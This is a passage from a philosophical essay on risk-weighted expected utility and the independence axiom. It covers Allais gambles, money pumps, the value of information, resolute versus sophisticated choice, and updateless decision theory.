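The square-root agent prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which is the Allais pattern. In Gamble 2, the losing ticket has a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, nearly twice its probability, while the ten tickets that win $5 million have a combined weight of only 0.01. The expected utility maximizer with the same utilities takes the riskier gamble both times.

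The philosopher Richard Pettigrew found a way to describe agents like the square-root agent as expected utility maximizers with unusual outcomes. His method treats the same prize in two gambles as two different outcomes, and it sets the utility of each by dividing the prize's contribution to the gamble's REU by its probability. In Gamble 2, winning $5 million then has a utility of 0.22 and winning $1 million has a utility of 1.09, so the bigger prize has the lower utility.

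Buchak objects that even this order isn't stable. If we subtract 1 from all the original utilities, which doesn't change the agent's preferences, the same method gives 0.12 for the $5 million and 0 for the $1 million. In any case, redescribing the agent doesn't change its choices, so it would lose money in the same situations.

### The comonotonic sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage stated a version of independence for events, which he called the sure-thing principle. If two gambles pay the same amount when some event doesn't happen, the choice between them shouldn't depend on that amount. The square-root agent violates this principle in the Allais gambles because its choice depends on the common payment from tickets 12 to 100.

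Buchak's theory keeps the principle only for gambles that are comonotonic, meaning that no two of them rank a pair of tickets in opposite orders. Gambles 2 and 3 are not comonotonic, because ticket 1 pays less than ticket 12 in Gamble 2 and more in Gamble 3. So the restricted principle doesn't apply to Allais's example, and the agent's choices don't violate it.

It does apply if tickets 12 to 100 always pay at least $5 million. Ticket 1 then never pays more than tickets 2 to 11, which never pay more than the rest. The square-root agent takes the risky prize on the first eleven tickets by a margin of 0.21, whether the other tickets pay $5 million or $50 million. An REU maximizer therefore ignores common payments as long as they don't change the order of the tickets from worst to best.

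### Paying not to know

Suppose the square-root agent has to choose between Gamble 1 and Gamble 2, and an informant offers to tell it beforehand, for free, whether one of the first eleven tickets has come up. If none has, both gambles pay $1 million, so the choice doesn't matter. If one has, the agent has to choose between a sure $1 million, with a value of 1, and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, with a value of (10/11)² × 2.236, or about 1.85. It takes the chance of $5 million.

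A sophisticated agent foresees this. If it listened to the informant, it would end up with Gamble 2, worth 0.9925, while choosing in ignorance would leave it with Gamble 1, worth 1. It therefore refuses the free information. If the informant intends to speak unless paid, the agent will pay any amount c, in millions of dollars, for which √(1 − c) is more than 0.9925, or up to about $15,000.

This is a certain loss, as in a money pump. After paying, the agent has about $985,000 whichever ticket comes up, but it could have let the informant speak, taken the sure million anyway and paid nothing. It would pay the same amount in the previous section's pump that starts from a sure $1 million, where an exploiter threatens to offer the risky prize if one of the first eleven tickets comes up.

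That second threat would be expensive to carry out. Gamble 2 pays $1.39 million on average, so an exploiter who had to make the offer would lose $390,000 on average in the hope of collecting $15,000. Speaking costs the informant nothing, so the information version is more worrying in practice, though it still requires someone who knows about the draw and the agent's preferences and can credibly threaten to talk.

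The agent doesn't avoid free information in every problem of this kind. With Gambles 3 and 4, it prefers the risky prize both before and after it learns that one of the first eleven tickets has come up, so it has no reason to avoid learning this. But Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved that every violation of independence leads the agent to refuse free information in some problem. The proof assumes that the agent can compare all lotteries, has transitive preferences and foresees its later choices, and that the information changes only its beliefs. It doesn't cover, for example, someone who would rather not know because knowing brings responsibility.

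*Lecture 5*, a set of lecture notes (Briggs, 2014), describes a different tree on which naive agents go wrong. The agent first chooses between Gamble 1 and Gamble 2 plus a bonus. If it takes Gamble 1 and one of the first eleven tickets comes up, it can then switch to Gamble 2 without the bonus. A naive square-root agent will turn down a bonus of up to about $11,000, because Gamble 1 still looks better, and then switch. It ends up with Gamble 2 and no bonus, when it could have had both. The agent has missed a certain gain, although nobody has taken money from it.

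### Was the better plan available?

Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that losses like these count against REU theory. Briggs reasons that it is irrational to choose a plan when another available plan would have a better outcome in every state, and that REU theory sometimes permits such a choice. In the main example, Rhoda can have the information together with a bonus. The square-root agent would turn down both, even if the bonus were $11,000, because it expects that it would choose Gamble 2 after accepting them. It could instead have accepted both and then taken the sure million.

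Buchak accepts the first premise and agrees that a naive Rhoda is irrational, but she denies that the better plan is available to a sophisticated Rhoda. Before the information arrives, Rhoda can't choose what she will do afterwards, and once she has refused it, she can't go back and accept it. Similarly, paying full price for baseball tickets is no mistake if you don't have a discount coupon, even though using one would be better wherever you sit.

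Briggs replies that the plan can be available to Rhoda without being available all at once, since she can take each step when it comes. Buchak thinks the answer depends on what an agent is. If an agent is a series of momentary selves, each of which can reward, restrict or persuade the later ones but can't choose for them, then sophisticated choice makes sense and the better plan isn't available to any of them. If an agent is instead one thing that lasts through time and controls whole plans, it should pick the best plan and stick to it, which would avoid the loss. Buchak sees no view of agency on which an agent should treat its later choices as fixed and the better plan is also available to it.

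Buchak compares a sophisticated Rhoda to two people, one who decides whether to get the information and one who chooses between the gambles afterwards. Each does the best they can given what the other will do, yet they reach a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. On the usual view in game theory, this is bad luck and neither is irrational. She grants that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice and also thinks it irrational to end up with a dominated plan must reject REU theory.

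Ahmed objects that a sophisticated chooser rules out a plan because it won't follow the plan, which doesn't mean that it can't. In his example, Charlie prefers one glass of wine to none, and none to two, but he knows that after one glass he will want a second, so he sensibly drinks nothing. One glass was still available to him, since he could have stopped there had he wanted to, and we would normally say that his weakness of will left him worse off. Ahmed thinks the REU maximizer's change of preference leaves it worse off in the same way.

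Ahmed seems to be right about the word "available", but his comparison between the REU maximizer, Bob, and an expected utility maximizer, Alice, goes too far. Bob pays $1 to avoid the information. Alice prefers the sure million throughout, doesn't pay, and ends up $1 ahead. Ahmed presents the two as having the same utilities, but if Bob's risk function is convex, he takes the risky prize after the information only if $5 million has more than 1.1 times the utility of $1 million for him. An expected utility maximizer with those utilities would take Gamble 2 from the start. It would do better than Bob on 99 tickets, but on ticket 1 it would get nothing while Bob got $999,999. The objection that Bob does worse than he could have done still holds, because it doesn't depend on the comparison with Alice.

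According to Ahmed, Buchak also argues in her book that information can be risky. If ticket 1 has come up, learning that the ticket is among the first eleven raises the agent's probability for tickets 2 to 11 from 10% to 91%, so it takes the risky prize and gets nothing. Buchak describes this as a risk of moving further from the truth. However, the agent's probability for ticket 1 also rises, from 1% to 9%, so by the usual measures of accuracy its beliefs improve even in this case. The agent fears how it will act on the information. Ahmed finds this incoherent, because if we raise the payoffs of Gamble 2 slightly, the agent knows beforehand that it will be glad to have the information, whatever it learns. Buchak answers that the agent has one suitable perspective before the information and another afterwards, and that neither is better.

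The informant keeps the $15,000 whoever is right about rationality. If the agent is a series of selves, the informant has made money from a disagreement between two of them. The earlier self has a reason to restrict the later self's choices, but not to replace it with an expected utility maximizer that has the same utilities, because that successor would take Gamble 2, which the earlier self is paying to avoid. The earlier self could build a maximizer with a different utility function, one that values $5 million at less than 1.1 times $1 million. This successor would refuse Gamble 2, but it would also choose Gamble 3 over Gamble 4, which the square-root agent doesn't want.

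### Bets bought and sold

Critics have also tried to exploit REU maximizers with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Briggs's lecture notes contain an attempt that fails, in which the agent has r(p) = p² and values every dollar equally. A fair coin will be tossed twice.

| Result of the tosses | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads both times | $200 | $100 | $100 |
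| Heads, then tails | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Tails, then heads | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Tails both times | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Value to the agent | $62.50 | $25 | $25 |

Bets 2 and 3 together pay exactly what Bet 1 pays. So a dealer might hope to sell the agent Bet 1 for $62 and buy Bets 2 and 3 from it for $26 each. The payoffs would cancel out, and the agent would lose $10.

But the agent wouldn't sell Bet 2 for $26. If it starts with no bets, selling means accepting an even chance of having to pay $100. The value of this is −100 + 0.25 × 100 = −75, so the agent would demand at least $75. Its buying and selling prices differ because it gives extra weight to the worse outcome, which is the bet paying nothing when the agent buys and the bet paying out when it sells.

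If the agent already holds Bet 1, selling Bet 2 would leave it with the payoffs of Bet 3. The value of its position would fall from $62.50 to $25, so it would ask at least $37.50 for Bet 2. It would then ask at least $25 for the remaining position. These minimum prices add up to $62.50, so the dealer makes nothing. The two bets are worth more together than apart because one can pay when the other doesn't. The dealer could exploit an agent that valued a package by adding up the separate values of its parts, but an REU maximizer doesn't do that.

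The philosopher James Joyce found a harder case, which Buchak answers in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). Jacob has the same risk function and also values money linearly. One bookie will sell him a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 if an event with a probability of 0.3 occurs. A second bookie will then buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Taken alone, the bet is worth 9 cents to Jacob (0.3² = 0.09), so he won't pay 10 cents for it. He would want at least 51 cents to take the other side, since −1 + 0.7² = −0.51, so he refuses the second offer too and misses a sure gain of 40 cents.

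Buchak agrees with Joyce that declining the first bet gives Jacob no reason to change his price for the second. But she argues that if Jacob knows about both offers, he will accept the first. Either trade alone is worth −1 cent to him, making neither is worth 0 cents, and making both is worth 40 cents. He doesn't need to commit to the plan, because once he holds the first bet, he would sell it for as little as 9 cents and so will accept 50.

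If Jacob doesn't know that the second offer is coming, he may well refuse both. Buchak says this isn't irrational, because he never sees a path to free money and rejects it. That seems fair, and he isn't being exploited under the definition of a money pump either. But refusing both puts him at a competitive disadvantage to an expected utility maximizer whose utility is linear in money. That agent values the bet at 30 cents, so it would buy at 10 cents and sell at 50 without knowing about future offers.

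### Gambles inside gambles

Jacob avoids the loss by considering both bets together, but this is difficult in general. Briggs's other complaint about REU theory is that parts of a gamble have no fixed value, which deprives the agent of a useful way to simplify its decisions. An expected utility maximizer can work out what a gamble is worth once, and then treat it as a prize of that value inside any bigger gamble. The square-root agent can't do this, because its preference between two prizes can depend on the rest of the gamble. On its own, the risky prize is worth 1.85 to the agent and the safe prize 1, but when the other 89 tickets pay $1 million, the agent prefers the gamble with the safe prize. If it considers each part separately to save effort, it will make mistakes like Jacob's when he considers each bet separately.

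The Allais gambles themselves pose a problem for REU maximization because, as Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg pointed out in 2017, their prizes are not final outcomes. A million dollars might pay for a house with good neighbours or one with lead in the soil, so the prize is itself a gamble, and an REU maximizer has to apply the risk function to what eventually happens. Thoma and Weisberg modelled each amount of money as a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. With a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ produces the Allais pattern. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents between 2.05 and 2.9 do, but the agent then has to be almost perfectly certain that its life would go better with the million than without it.

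In this model, the square-root agent stops making the Allais choices when the standard deviation passes about 0.07. Even the "sure" million is then uncertain, so it loses most of its advantage over Gamble 2. The agent prefers Gamble 2 from the start and won't pay the informant anything. Ordinary uncertainty about what money will bring can therefore remove this opportunity for exploitation. The agent still violates independence, so by Wakker's argument it will avoid information in some other problem.

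Buchak makes two replies to Thoma and Weisberg. The first is that their model uses the wrong numbers and the wrong shape of distribution. For most people, $5 million is probably worth less than twice as much as $1 million, and having a million mainly makes the worst outcomes less likely. She therefore models having a million with a long tail of unlikely bad outcomes, and having nothing with a long tail of unlikely good ones. If $5 million is worth 1.3 times as much as $1 million, r(p) = p² produces the Allais pattern with a standard deviation of up to about 0.17. She admits this is speculative, since nobody knows how people with Allais preferences see these sums.

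Her second reply is that people asked about Allais's gambles take the amounts at face value, just as people asked about a runaway trolley don't propose to jump in front of it themselves. On this view, the example only has to show that a certain kind of reasoning is sensible. Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue in *No escape from Allais* that both replies have technical and philosophical problems. The second reply seems to protect the theory by making the example less informative, because if real money is never a final outcome, we can infer little from the Allais choices about what an REU maximizer would do with real money.

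It is also unclear how many people reason as Buchak describes. Joyce thinks people make the Allais choices because they dislike losses and because how a choice is described affects what they count as a loss. Buchak cites a 2003 study by Adam Oliver, who offered 38 people versions of the gambles with health outcomes instead of money. Fourteen made the Allais choices, and seven of these explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's theory, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three gave a mixture. These numbers are tiny. The later experiment by Bernheim and colleagues found that people don't weight outcomes by rank, which counts against Buchak's account of what people do but doesn't bear on her claim about what they may rationally do.

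### Infinite weight on the worst outcome

Buchak's risk function runs from 0 to 1. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, considers other ranges. Any risk function with a finite range ranks all gambles in the same way as some function that runs from 0 to 1, so an agent who uses it is as exploitable as one who uses that function.

Letting the risk function r have an infinite range allows new decision rules. One of Easwaran's examples is r(p) = −log(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. An agent with this function gives infinite weight to the worst outcome, so it prefers whichever gamble has the better worst case. If the worst cases are equal, it compares the rest using finite weights. Unlike an agent that follows the classic maximin rule and compares only worst cases, it always prefers a gamble that improves some outcome without making any other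 outcome worse. It violates two of Buchak's axioms, which are meant to stop any outcome from having infinite weight.

An agent with this risk function and the same square-root utilities still makes the Allais choices. It prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because the worst case is better. Gambles 3 and 4 have the same worst case, so it compares them using the finite weights, which give values of about 0.117 and 0.236, and it prefers Gamble 4. But this agent won't pay the informant, because the information wouldn't change its choice. If it learned that one of the first eleven tickets had come up, it would still take the sure million, which has the better worst case.

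Easwaran's agent is vulnerable on the other pair, Gambles 3 and 4. Suppose it holds Gamble 4, and an exploiter will offer it a sure $1 million in exchange for the risky prize if one of the first eleven tickets comes up. It would accept, which would turn Gamble 4 into Gamble 3, even though it prefers Gamble 4 beforehand. It would therefore like to prevent the offer, but it won't pay even a dollar in advance, because it would owe the fee whichever ticket came up, and that would make its worst case worse. The square-root agent with r(p) = p² would refuse the offer because it prefers the risky prize.

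The exploiter can get around this by taking the fee only out of winnings. The agent would then promise up to about $3.8 million of the $5 million prize to avoid receiving the later offer, although it could keep the whole prize by refusing that offer. It would lose the fee on ten of the hundred tickets and nothing on the other ninety. Infinite weight on the worst case therefore protects the agent from a sure loss in this problem, but not from giving away most of a possible gain for nothing.

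Easwaran also considers risk functions that give infinite weight to both the worst and the best outcome. An agent with such a function can't compare two gambles if one has the better worst case and the other has the better best case. Gambles 1 and 2 are such a pair, as are the safe and risky prizes. The pumps above don't work on this agent because it has no preference to reverse, but its preferences violate completeness as well as independence.

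## The agent that sticks to its plan

The pumps in the last two sections take money from agents that would abandon their best plan, or that pay because they foresee abandoning it. An agent that ranks whole plans and then carries out the best one loses nothing to these pumps, and it can still make both Allais choices.

In the pump that starts from a sure $1 million, an exploiter will offer to swap the million for the risky prize if one of the first eleven tickets comes up, unless the agent pays $1 to prevent the offer. The agent would accept this swap if somebody offered it unexpectedly.

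1. Before the draw, the agent compares three plans. Refusing everything gives it Gamble 1. Paying the exploiter gives it Gamble 1 less $1. Waiting for the offer and accepting it gives it Gamble 2.
2. It ranks the plans in that order, so it adopts the plan of refusing everything and keeps its dollar.
3. If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, it gets $1 million and the exploiter makes no offer.
4. If one of the first eleven comes up, the exploiter makes his offer. Considering only what lies ahead, the agent would accept. But accepting belongs to the plan that amounted to Gamble 2, so it refuses and keeps $1 million.

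Suppose instead that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. Refusing the exchange then amounts to Gamble 3 and accepting it to Gamble 4, so the agent plans to accept, and does. It chooses differently after the same event, between the same two prizes, because of what the other 89 tickets would have paid. It therefore violates separability, one of the two conditions from which Hammond derives independence.

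The same protection applies in any money pump, where the agent ends up with a worse version of the lottery X it would have had by refusing every offer. An agent that ranks plans by their lotteries, and always prefers X to a worse version of X, won't adopt a plan that leads to the worse version while it can still plan to refuse every offer. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works even on agents with foresight because the exploiter is persistent, but a resolute chooser avoids it too.

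However, sticking to a plan would also protect the professor with circular preferences, who could plan to refuse every swap and keep his first contract. He would need some extra rule to choose this plan, because for each contract he could end up with, there is another he prefers. So avoiding exploitation by being resolute doesn't show that an agent's preferences are reasonable.

The theory of resolute choice comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, author of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His agent doesn't reconsider its plan along the way. The drawback appears in step 4, where the agent turns down a prize worth about $4.5 million on average to keep $1 million.

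### Risks already run

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends an agent that makes the same choices without having to resist a temptation to abandon its plan. He thinks that a risk the agent has already run is gone, like something it has consumed, but may still affect what it should prefer next.

Suppose a function V gives the agent's ranking of lotteries at the start. With probability p it reaches a choice between X and Y, and otherwise it gets Z. An agent that satisfies separability compares V(X) with V(Y) when it gets there. Machina's agent compares

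V(pX + (1 − p)Z) with V(pY + (1 − p)Z).

When the exploiter offers the risky prize, Machina's agent compares Gamble 1 with Gamble 2 and prefers to keep the million. It made the same comparison at the start, so it always carries out its plan.

In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and would rather toss a coin for it than simply give it to Abigail or to Benjamin. The coin lands heads, so Abigail should get the treat. If the mother looked only at what was still possible, she would face the same options as before and would prefer another toss, and then another, and neither child would ever get the treat. A dealer could charge her a penny for each toss. A sensible mother gives Abigail the treat because Benjamin has already had his chance, so it seems that what might have happened can matter to a choice.

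*Money-Pump Arguments* gives the earlier reply, which counts fairness as part of the outcome. The past then matters to the mother only because it affects the outcome she gets now.

This reply seems right about the mother, but if so, she doesn't violate independence, and her example can't help the Allais chooser much. Machina needs a case in which a past risk matters even though it doesn't change the outcome. The Allais chooser's nearest equivalent to fairness is regret about the lost million, which raises the problems of redescription discussed earlier. Machina's formula doesn't depend on the example, though, and an agent that follows the formula is consistent.

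### Six ways to be resolute

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops sounding plausible once someone explains how it works. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions, three of which he finds in McClennen's writings, and rejects all six. The versions differ in what happens when the exploiter offers the risky prize.

On the **counter-preferential approach**, the agent prefers the risky prize but refuses it anyway. Gustafsson objects that the agent's preferences already take account of everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier defends following the plan because it gives the agent something better than it could have expected without the plan, in this case a sure million instead of Gamble 2. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that the alternative is now the risky prize, which the agent prefers to the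 million. The best answer is that the present comparison is not the only one that counts.

On the **revision approach**, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants the risky prize. Gustafsson thinks defenders of this approach concede his argument, because an agent that has to change its preferences to escape exploitation had the wrong ones to begin with. He would say the same of people who stop falling for a money pump after a few rounds. He also points out that the original decision tree doesn't include the option of changing one's preferences. If we add that option and make it cost $2, the agent will pay the exploiter $1 instead.

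But the change can be very small. The agent only has to rank two prizes differently in one decision tree, and it can keep the preferences between whole lotteries that it wanted to protect, including the Allais preferences. The cost of revision also limits what an exploiter can charge, so if storing a plan takes a machine almost no resources, the exploiter can gain very little.

According to the **constraint approach**, an agent that has adopted a plan can no longer deviate from it. This is hard to believe of people, since someone who has decided to refuse an offer can still accept it. Gustafsson adds that an agent that removes its own later options has used an additional option at the start, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. That option may be unavailable or expensive. A defender can reply that some machines can't deviate from a stored plan. In that case, the exploiter's decision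 tree is wrong because it includes a later choice that the machine doesn't have. The machine keeps its money, but this doesn't show that an agent that does have the later choice should refuse the offer.

On the **second-order approach**, the agent still wants the risky prize but has a preference about its preferences, which favours being steadfast and outweighs the others. Gustafsson objects that the axioms apply to what an agent prefers all things considered, so any wish to be steadfast should already be included. His objection is stronger than the reply that people do have such conflicts, as when a smoker wants a cigarette and wishes they didn't. If the wish decides what the smoker does, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count as part of their overall preference.

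The **fine-grained approach** accepts that point and counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome. The agent prefers "a million, having kept to the plan" to "the risky prize, having broken it". Gustafsson asks why the agent should care. Its reasons for adopting the plan have lapsed, and having once made a decision isn't a new reason. If the agent instead cares about not being money pumped, he thinks it is worrying about a sunk cost, because what it could have kept earlier is no longer available. He says the same about the start of a pump, when nothing is lost yet, because the agent can predict that it won't keep what it has and so should treat it as already lost.

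Many people value carrying out what they have resolved to do, and it isn't obvious that this is irrational. Robert Nozick, whom Gustafsson cites as an opponent, rejects the view that we should ignore sunk costs. But even if this reply succeeds, it may not help a critic of independence. Once outcomes include whether the agent kept its plan, the Allais chooser may no longer violate independence, and the reply would then defend an expected utility maximizer with an unusual concern for plans.

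The last option is the **conservative approach**, in which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This doesn't help the Allais chooser, because it prefers to deviate and take the risky prize. It helps agents that can't compare some options, like the one in the previous section that gives infinite weight to both the worst and the best outcome. That agent can't rank Gamble 1 against Gamble 2, so it might swap Gamble 1 for Gamble 2 and then swap back for Gamble 1 less $1. A conservative agent that had planned to keep Gamble 2 after the first swap would refuse to swap back.

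Gustafsson objects that if the agent doesn't prefer its plan to the alternative, deviating can't be irrational. He defends this in a forum discussion by saying that what the agent could have chosen earlier shouldn't concern it now. But the agent can stay safe just by habitually sticking to its plans when it has no preference, even if rationality doesn't require this. Sticking to plans in this way would also block Gustafsson's money pump for completeness, which matters here because his arguments for the stronger versions of independence rely on completeness.

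### Acting against a present preference

Much of this depends on whether it is irrational to choose against one's present preference. In ordinary cases it surely is. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, all things considered, but takes the coffee has made a mistake, because they get less of what they want by the only standard they have.

The resolute Allais chooser refuses the risky prize after the draw, though it would take the prize if it ranked its options from scratch at that point. It refuses because taking the prize would leave it with Gamble 2, which it ranked lower before the draw. Gustafsson favors the later ranking because he thinks the plan no longer serves the agent's ends. But as Thoma argued, this depends on whether those ends are the lotteries still open to the agent or the lotteries as they stood at the outset. If they are the lotteries as they stood at the outset, the agent's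 ends haven't changed and the plan still serves them. So Gustafsson's objection seems to assume separability, which it was supposed to support.

A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* defends separability more directly, arguing that an agent that violates it passes up an option that would better satisfy its present preferences. The commenter finds it odd to accept an axiom because it prevents money pumps and then reject separability, when both have the same rationale. In our example, refusing the exchange costs the agent about $3.5 million on average, though it isn't certain to lose by refusing, because one of the eleven tickets would leave it with nothing if it accepted. Before the draw, the average cost is about $390,000. Anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 pays this much to be cautious, and the agent has agreed to do so.

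It is even less clear that the objection applies to a machine built to execute policies. Suppose engineers write a program that ranks every policy once, stores the best one as a table that pairs observations with actions, and afterwards only looks up what to do. When the exploiter makes his offer, the program finds the entry for "first eleven tickets, offer of the risky prize" and refuses without comparing any options.

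*Money-Pump Arguments* defines a preference as a disposition to rank the options in a certain way if one were to compare them. If the program still contains its ranking code, and that code would rank the risky prize first when run on the two prizes alone, then the program arguably prefers the risky prize and acts against this preference. If the engineers have deleted the code, the program has no such disposition but behaves identically. It would be strange if deleting unused code made the program rational. The charge of irrationality makes more sense for a person who feels drawn to the risky prize than for a lookup table.

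Gustafsson could reply that the program makes no choices after the start, so the tree with a later choice doesn't apply to it. He would then keep his claim about rational preferences, but a money pump would still fail against the program.

A program that keeps its ranking code and can rewrite its table is less likely to stick to its plan. When the offer comes, it might evaluate whether to change the entry. If it considers only the outcomes that are still possible, it will change "refuse" to "accept" and behave like a naive chooser. To stay resolute, it also has to evaluate rewrites by the ranking it made at the start.

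### Caring about what didn't happen

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay by Ihor Kendiukhov, connects resolute choice with updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy that looks best before observing anything and follows it whatever it observes later. The essay appeared on 8 March 2026, according to the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), and draws on a comment that the mathematician Scott Garrabrant left in December 2022 under the post *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*.

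Garrabrant calls expected utility maximization a mistake. He says every argument he knows for utility assumes that when you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. He finds this assumption in an essay by Yudkowsky, where an agent sees how a coin has landed and then considers only the chances that remain. Garrabrant thinks reflectively stable agents keep caring about the other worlds and use the observation to decide which part of their policy to carry out.

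The assumption is again separability, and Garrabrant is right that Hammond's proof needs it. An agent that still cares about the worlds in which tickets 12 to 100 came up has a reason to refuse the risky prize. It has a million in those worlds, so a policy of refusing guarantees it a million whichever ticket comes up.

But giving up the assumption doesn't commit an agent to violating independence. As another commenter on Kendiukhov's essay replied, an updateless agent can have a utility function and simply apply it to policies. For ordinary chance events, this makes no difference to what it does. If a policy leads to X with probability p and to Z otherwise, its expected utility is

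p × EU(X) + (1 − p) × EU(Z).

If the agent's choice can't affect Z, the policy that picks the best X has the highest total. An updateless expected utility maximizer therefore makes the same choice between the safe and the risky prize whatever the other 89 tickets pay.

Updating matters when the agent's choice in one world affects what happens in another. This example is simplified from a commenter's, with our own amounts. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $1 whichever way it lands. The predictor also fines the agent $100 if it predicted that the agent would have refused had the coin landed the other way.

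| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Pay only on heads | −$101 | $0 | −$50.50 |
| Pay only on tails | $0 | −$101 | −$50.50 |
| Never pay | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |

An agent that stops caring about tails once it sees heads reasons that the $100 fine depends on what it would have done on tails, so refusing to pay saves it $1. It reasons the same way when it sees tails, so it loses $100 either way. The updateless agent always pays and loses $1. It maximizes expected utility over policies, which doesn't violate independence.

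So giving up updating and giving up independence are separate decisions. Kendiukhov's essay presents updateless decision theory as converging on the rejection of independence, but in a later comment he treats how an agent works out which lottery each action leads to as a separate question from how it ranks the lotteries. He accepts that a theory related to updateless decision theory can be combined with expected utility maximization.

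Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, writes in the thread that it came partly from his doubts about independence in 2009. But his first write-up used expected utility as a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics, a problem he believes is still open.

In a 2012 post discussed by Kendiukhov, *Why You Must Maximize Expected Utility*, Benja Fallenstein argues that an updateless agent should keep independence. Fallenstein imagines a genie choosing among giant lookup tables that specify what to do in every situation, and compares independence to a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a course of action more attractive to you, and the other result would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive than you do.

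The resolute Allais chooser has to reject Fallenstein's rule. An agent that considers what lies ahead would find the risky prize more attractive if it learned that one of the first eleven tickets had come up, and learning that none had would make no difference. Yet the resolute agent prefers Gamble 1 beforehand. Kendiukhov replies that Fallenstein's genie stands outside time, unlike real agents. But as a commenter pointed out, resolute and updateless agents also stand outside time in this sense, since they choose a whole policy at once. The better reply is that the rule is equivalent to independence, as Fallenstein says, so someone who finds the Allais choices reasonable has no separate reason to accept it.

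### Thornley's correction and the moment of planning

Kendiukhov's essay originally presented sophisticated choice, along with resolute choice, as a safe way to violate independence. After Elliott Thornley objected, Kendiukhov conceded in a footnote that sophisticated choosers are exploitable in a way that resolute choosers are not. The essay's case therefore depends more on resolute choice than it did before.

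Another commenter tried to show that the losses could be enormous. In the example, an agent dying in the desert values its life at $1 million, and a driver will rescue it only if it will pay $100 on reaching the city. If the agent is a sophisticated chooser, it knows that it won't want to pay once it is safe. It would therefore give $999,999 for a side deal that refunds a little over $100 if it pays the driver, since paying would then be worthwhile. An exploiter then undoes the deal with a new offer and charges the same amount again, without end. A reader objected that this works only if the agent keeps failing to expect the next offer, and the commenter agreed that the agent would pay only a limited number of times, perhaps once.

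A resolute chooser would pay the $100 and live. An expected utility maximizer that satisfies separability has the same problem in the desert, so Allais preferences aren't the cause. One reader concluded that an agent that looks only ahead would choose to stop being that kind of agent if it could. If so, losses like this one push both maximizers and non-maximizers toward resoluteness.

Thornley also presented Kendiukhov with Gustafsson's objections in the form of a dilemma. A resolute agent either acts against its preferences or changes them, and changing them doesn't defend the old ones. Kendiukhov answered that his preferred agent, which maximizes the long-run growth of its wealth, does neither, because its preference was always about the whole course of events. This is close to Machina's position, and it avoids the dilemma. But as another commenter objected, any dynamically consistent agent,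 including an expected utility maximizer, sticks to its plan. To show that his agent is resolute in the relevant sense, Kendiukhov needed a case in which the agent would deviate from its plan if it looked only ahead, and his essay doesn't give one.

Another objection in the thread applies to resolute choice in general. The theory needs a special moment at which the agent fixes its plan, and outside toy problems that begin when the game begins, no moment stands out. (The same commenter thinks sophisticated choice is worse off, because it needs a definite end.)

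For the square-root agent from the previous section, timing can matter a lot. Suppose a coin toss decides whether tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million (heads) or nothing (tails). Somebody then draws a ticket, and if it is one of the first eleven, the agent chooses between a sure $1 million and the risky prize. The coin lands heads, and the ticket drawn is one of the first eleven.

| When the agent fixed its plan | What it compared | What it takes |
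|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Whole plans covering heads and tails | The risky prize |
| After the toss but before the draw | Gamble 1 and Gamble 2 | The sure million |
| After the draw | The two prizes alone | The risky prize |

Before the toss, the agent's best plan is to take the risky prize on both heads and tails, which scores only slightly higher than taking the million both times (0.309 against 0.308). An expected utility maximizer would take the same prize no matter when it made its plan.

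The agent is safe from money pumps whichever of these starting points it uses, as long as it keeps to one. If it makes a new plan at each stage, it is a naive chooser again. Anyone who can influence when it starts planning can also influence what it chooses, without offering it anything.

An updateless agent avoids the arbitrary starting point by planning as if it had not yet observed anything. It is hard to say when that would have been for a person, though a machine's designers can choose a moment, such as the day they switch it on. But an REU maximizer that plans from that day has to take account of every risk it has faced since, including those that came to nothing, because any of them might change its choice between two prizes today.

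## The risk-averse agent facing many gambles and many rivals

An REU maximizer that plans its whole life at once has to consider the gambles it expects to face later as well as the risks it has already run. If there are enough gambles, it may choose almost like an expected utility maximizer without changing its decision rule. Competition could also make a whole population behave more like expected utility maximizers, if agents that violate independence lose their wealth to agents that don't.

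### One coin flip and a hundred

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down a coin flip that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would accept a hundred such flips. A hundred flips win $5,000 on average and have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall.

Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximizer that cares only about total wealth can't have both preferences if it would refuse the single flip at every level of wealth it might reach along the way. Refusing at all those levels would also require its utility function to flatten absurdly fast. Thoma (2019) calculates in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that once the colleague was $2,000 richer, an extra dollar could add at most 0.2% of the utility he would lose by losing a dollar today.

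An REU maximizer can have both preferences. Suppose the agent values each dollar equally and has r(p) = p², so that, as before, it values a gamble at the expected value of the worse of two independent plays. With one flip, the worse play is a loss with probability 0.75, so the gamble's value is 0.75 × (−100) + 0.25 × 200 = −$25.

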